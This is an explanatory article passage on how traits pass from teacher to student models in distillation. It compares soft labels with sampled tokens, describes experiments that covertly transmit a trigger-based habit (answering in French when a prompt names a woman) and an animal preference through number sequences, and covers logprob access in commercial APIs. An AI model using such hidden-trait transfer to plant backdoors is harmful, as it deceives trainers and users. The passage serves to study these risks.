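The student trained on soft labels learned part of a skill from lists of words. The student trained on sampled tokens learned only the format. All its answers consisted of four whole numbers, as the task requires, compared with 0.1% of the model's answers before training. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

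Sampled tokens did pass on a skill that the student already partly had. A teacher was trained to count letters and then answered unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, and training different layers raised the score to 59.8%. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve, scoring 26.6%. Strengthening an existing ability probably takes less information than building a new one, so noisy labels such as sampled tokens can be enough.

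More text may also make up for the missing probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and passed this habit on to a student through number sequences. With soft labels they used 90,000 sequences, and the student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. With sampled tokens they used 4.5 million sequences, but they also built the teacher differently, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

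Tang and colleagues likewise found that soft labels gave more consistent transfer with less training. In their soft-label experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher scored it. The soft labels directly showed part of the teacher's preference, because the teacher could give "bear" a high probability where the student had written something else. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer, but some remained when teacher and student were the same model.

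Restricting the loss to the teacher's 5 to 30 most likely tokens increased the transfer compared with using all 50,304, apparently because the least likely tokens diluted the signal. In ordinary language modelling, however, Anshumann and colleagues found that leaving out unlikely tokens did harm. Which part of a soft label to keep therefore depends on what the student is supposed to learn.

If a trainer wants the student to learn only to write lists of numbers, the teacher's preference for owls is label noise. Soft labels are then riskier than sampled text because they carry more information about the teacher, including traits the trainer doesn't want. Sampled text can still pass on some of those traits.

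### What commercial services return

Someone outside the company that runs a model can train only on what its service returns. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that soft-label distillation needs scores that many closed services don't provide.

OpenAI has a setting that returns the logarithms of token probabilities, or logprobs, but it doesn't work with every model. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

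Some of these models return probabilities when the user switches reasoning off. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them reliably from GPT-5.1 this way, except when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. The user receives probabilities only for a chosen number of the most likely tokens, so these are the same truncated soft labels that gave Anshumann and colleagues' student models a biased target.

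When reasoning is switched on, an outsider gets only the teacher's sampled text, which the owner can also alter, for example by antidistillation sampling. The outsider then cannot use the usual form of on-policy distillation, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote.
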